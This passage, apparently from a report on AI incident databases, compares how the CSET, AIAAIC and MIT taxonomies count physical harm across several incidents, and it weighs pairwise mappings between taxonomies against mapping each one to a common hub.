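The next table applies these terms to four real incidents and an invented one, the warehouse robot. The MIT answers for the Uber crash and the Facebook arrest come from the AIID, and the other answers follow from the definitions. In the fraud, which Hoffmann and Frase mention, criminals used a deepfake to steal several hundred thousand dollars from a British company in 2019.

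| Incident | CSET: physical injury | CSET: injury or physical damage | AIAAIC: physical harm | MIT: 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber car kills a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing 737 Max crashes kill 346 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot wrecks warehouse shelves, hurting nobody | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police arrest a man over a mistranslated post | No | No | No | Yes |
| Criminals use a deepfake to defraud a company | No | No | No | No |
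| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **3** | **4** |

CSET's total for injuries cannot be converted into a total in either of the other taxonomies. But if a researcher combines CSET's categories for injury and damage, the total matches AIAAIC's. This requires the individual records, because the Boeing crashes both killed people and destroyed aircraft, and adding the two CSET totals would count them twice.

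Even the combined totals would not always match. CSET counts pollution as physical damage, while AIAAIC has a separate type for environmental harm. If a sixth incident had polluted a river without hurting anyone or damaging property, CSET's combined total would rise to four and AIAAIC's would stay at three.

AIAAIC's three cases of physical harm mean there can be at most three injuries, but MIT's total for subdomain 7.3 sets no upper limit. If someone used an AI-guided weapon to injure a crowd, the incident would probably go under subdomain 4.2, which covers weapons, so the number of injuries would rise without changing the total for 7.3.

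A small test can make a poor mapping look exact. Without the robot and the arrest, CSET, AIAAIC and MIT would each have a total of two. A test should therefore include incidents that are likely to fall under one term but not another, such as those that damage property without injuring anyone.

A more detailed mapping might solve part of the problem. Annotators who use the specific harms that Abercrombie and colleagues defined, rather than AIAAIC's broad types, may be able to separate harm to people from harm to property. But a more detailed mapping can't fix the MIT total, because the label 7.3 contains no information about injuries, so someone would have to go back to the reports.

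### Separate mappings or a common hub

The best argument for mappings is that they let taxonomies keep serving different purposes without a central authority. Biodiversity scientists have taken this approach with two standards for describing their data, Darwin Core and MIxS. *Aligning Standards Communities for Omics Biodiversity Data* describes how a joint group linked them with an SSSOM table instead of merging them. The group warns that even closely related terms may differ in meaning and in the required format of their values.

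Mappings need ongoing maintenance because a change to either taxonomy can make them wrong. Each new release of a taxonomy means checking every mapping that involves it. The official ICD tables were updated annually for several years, but the last update came in 2018, according to Find-A-Code's *ICD-10-CM GEMs & RMs*. Codes added to ICD-10-CM since then have no official translation.

Mappings between the CSET and MIT taxonomies would be particularly awkward to maintain because neither has permanent identifiers for its terms. If MIT renumbered its list or CSET reworded a name, existing mappings could point to the wrong term or to none.

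The amount of work depends on how people arrange the mappings. Linking every pair of *n* taxonomies takes up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, one for each pair, while linking them all to a common hub takes *n*.

| Taxonomies to connect | Separate mappings for each pair | Mappings to a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7, as in the earlier comparison of AI taxonomies | 21 | 7 |
| 74, as in MIT's repository | 2,701 | 74 |
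| 214, as in the UMLS | 22,791 | 214 |

A hub saves no mappings when there are only three taxonomies, but the savings grow quickly as more are added. It also reduces later work, because if one of seven taxonomies publishes a new release, its steward has to check one mapping to the hub instead of six to the others. But a change to the hub itself can affect all seven.

The figures for separate mappings are upper limits on the number of pairs to map. Nobody needs to map GMF's technical causes to CSET's harms, for example, because they describe different things. But a pair may need more than one mapping if users have to translate in both directions and choose between several candidates, which is why the ICD tables came in two files.

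A hub can also lose information that a direct mapping would keep. If databases used MIT's domain taxonomy as their hub, they would have to map both CSET's injuries and AIAAIC's physical harms to categories such as 7.3, and the mappings would no longer show that one is broader than the other. A hub for AI harms would need terms at least as specific as the ones people want to compare, including one for physical injury.

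Somebody has to choose and maintain those terms, so a hub brings back some of the central authority that mappings were supposed to avoid. But its steward would have less power than the steward of a compulsory taxonomy, because CSET or AIAAIC could keep its own definitions and reject a proposed match. Hoffmann and Frase designed the CSET framework for a similar arrangement, in which organisations can adapt it to their needs and then map their versions back to the common core. Mylius's severity categories would be a natural place to start, because he adapted them from CSET's.
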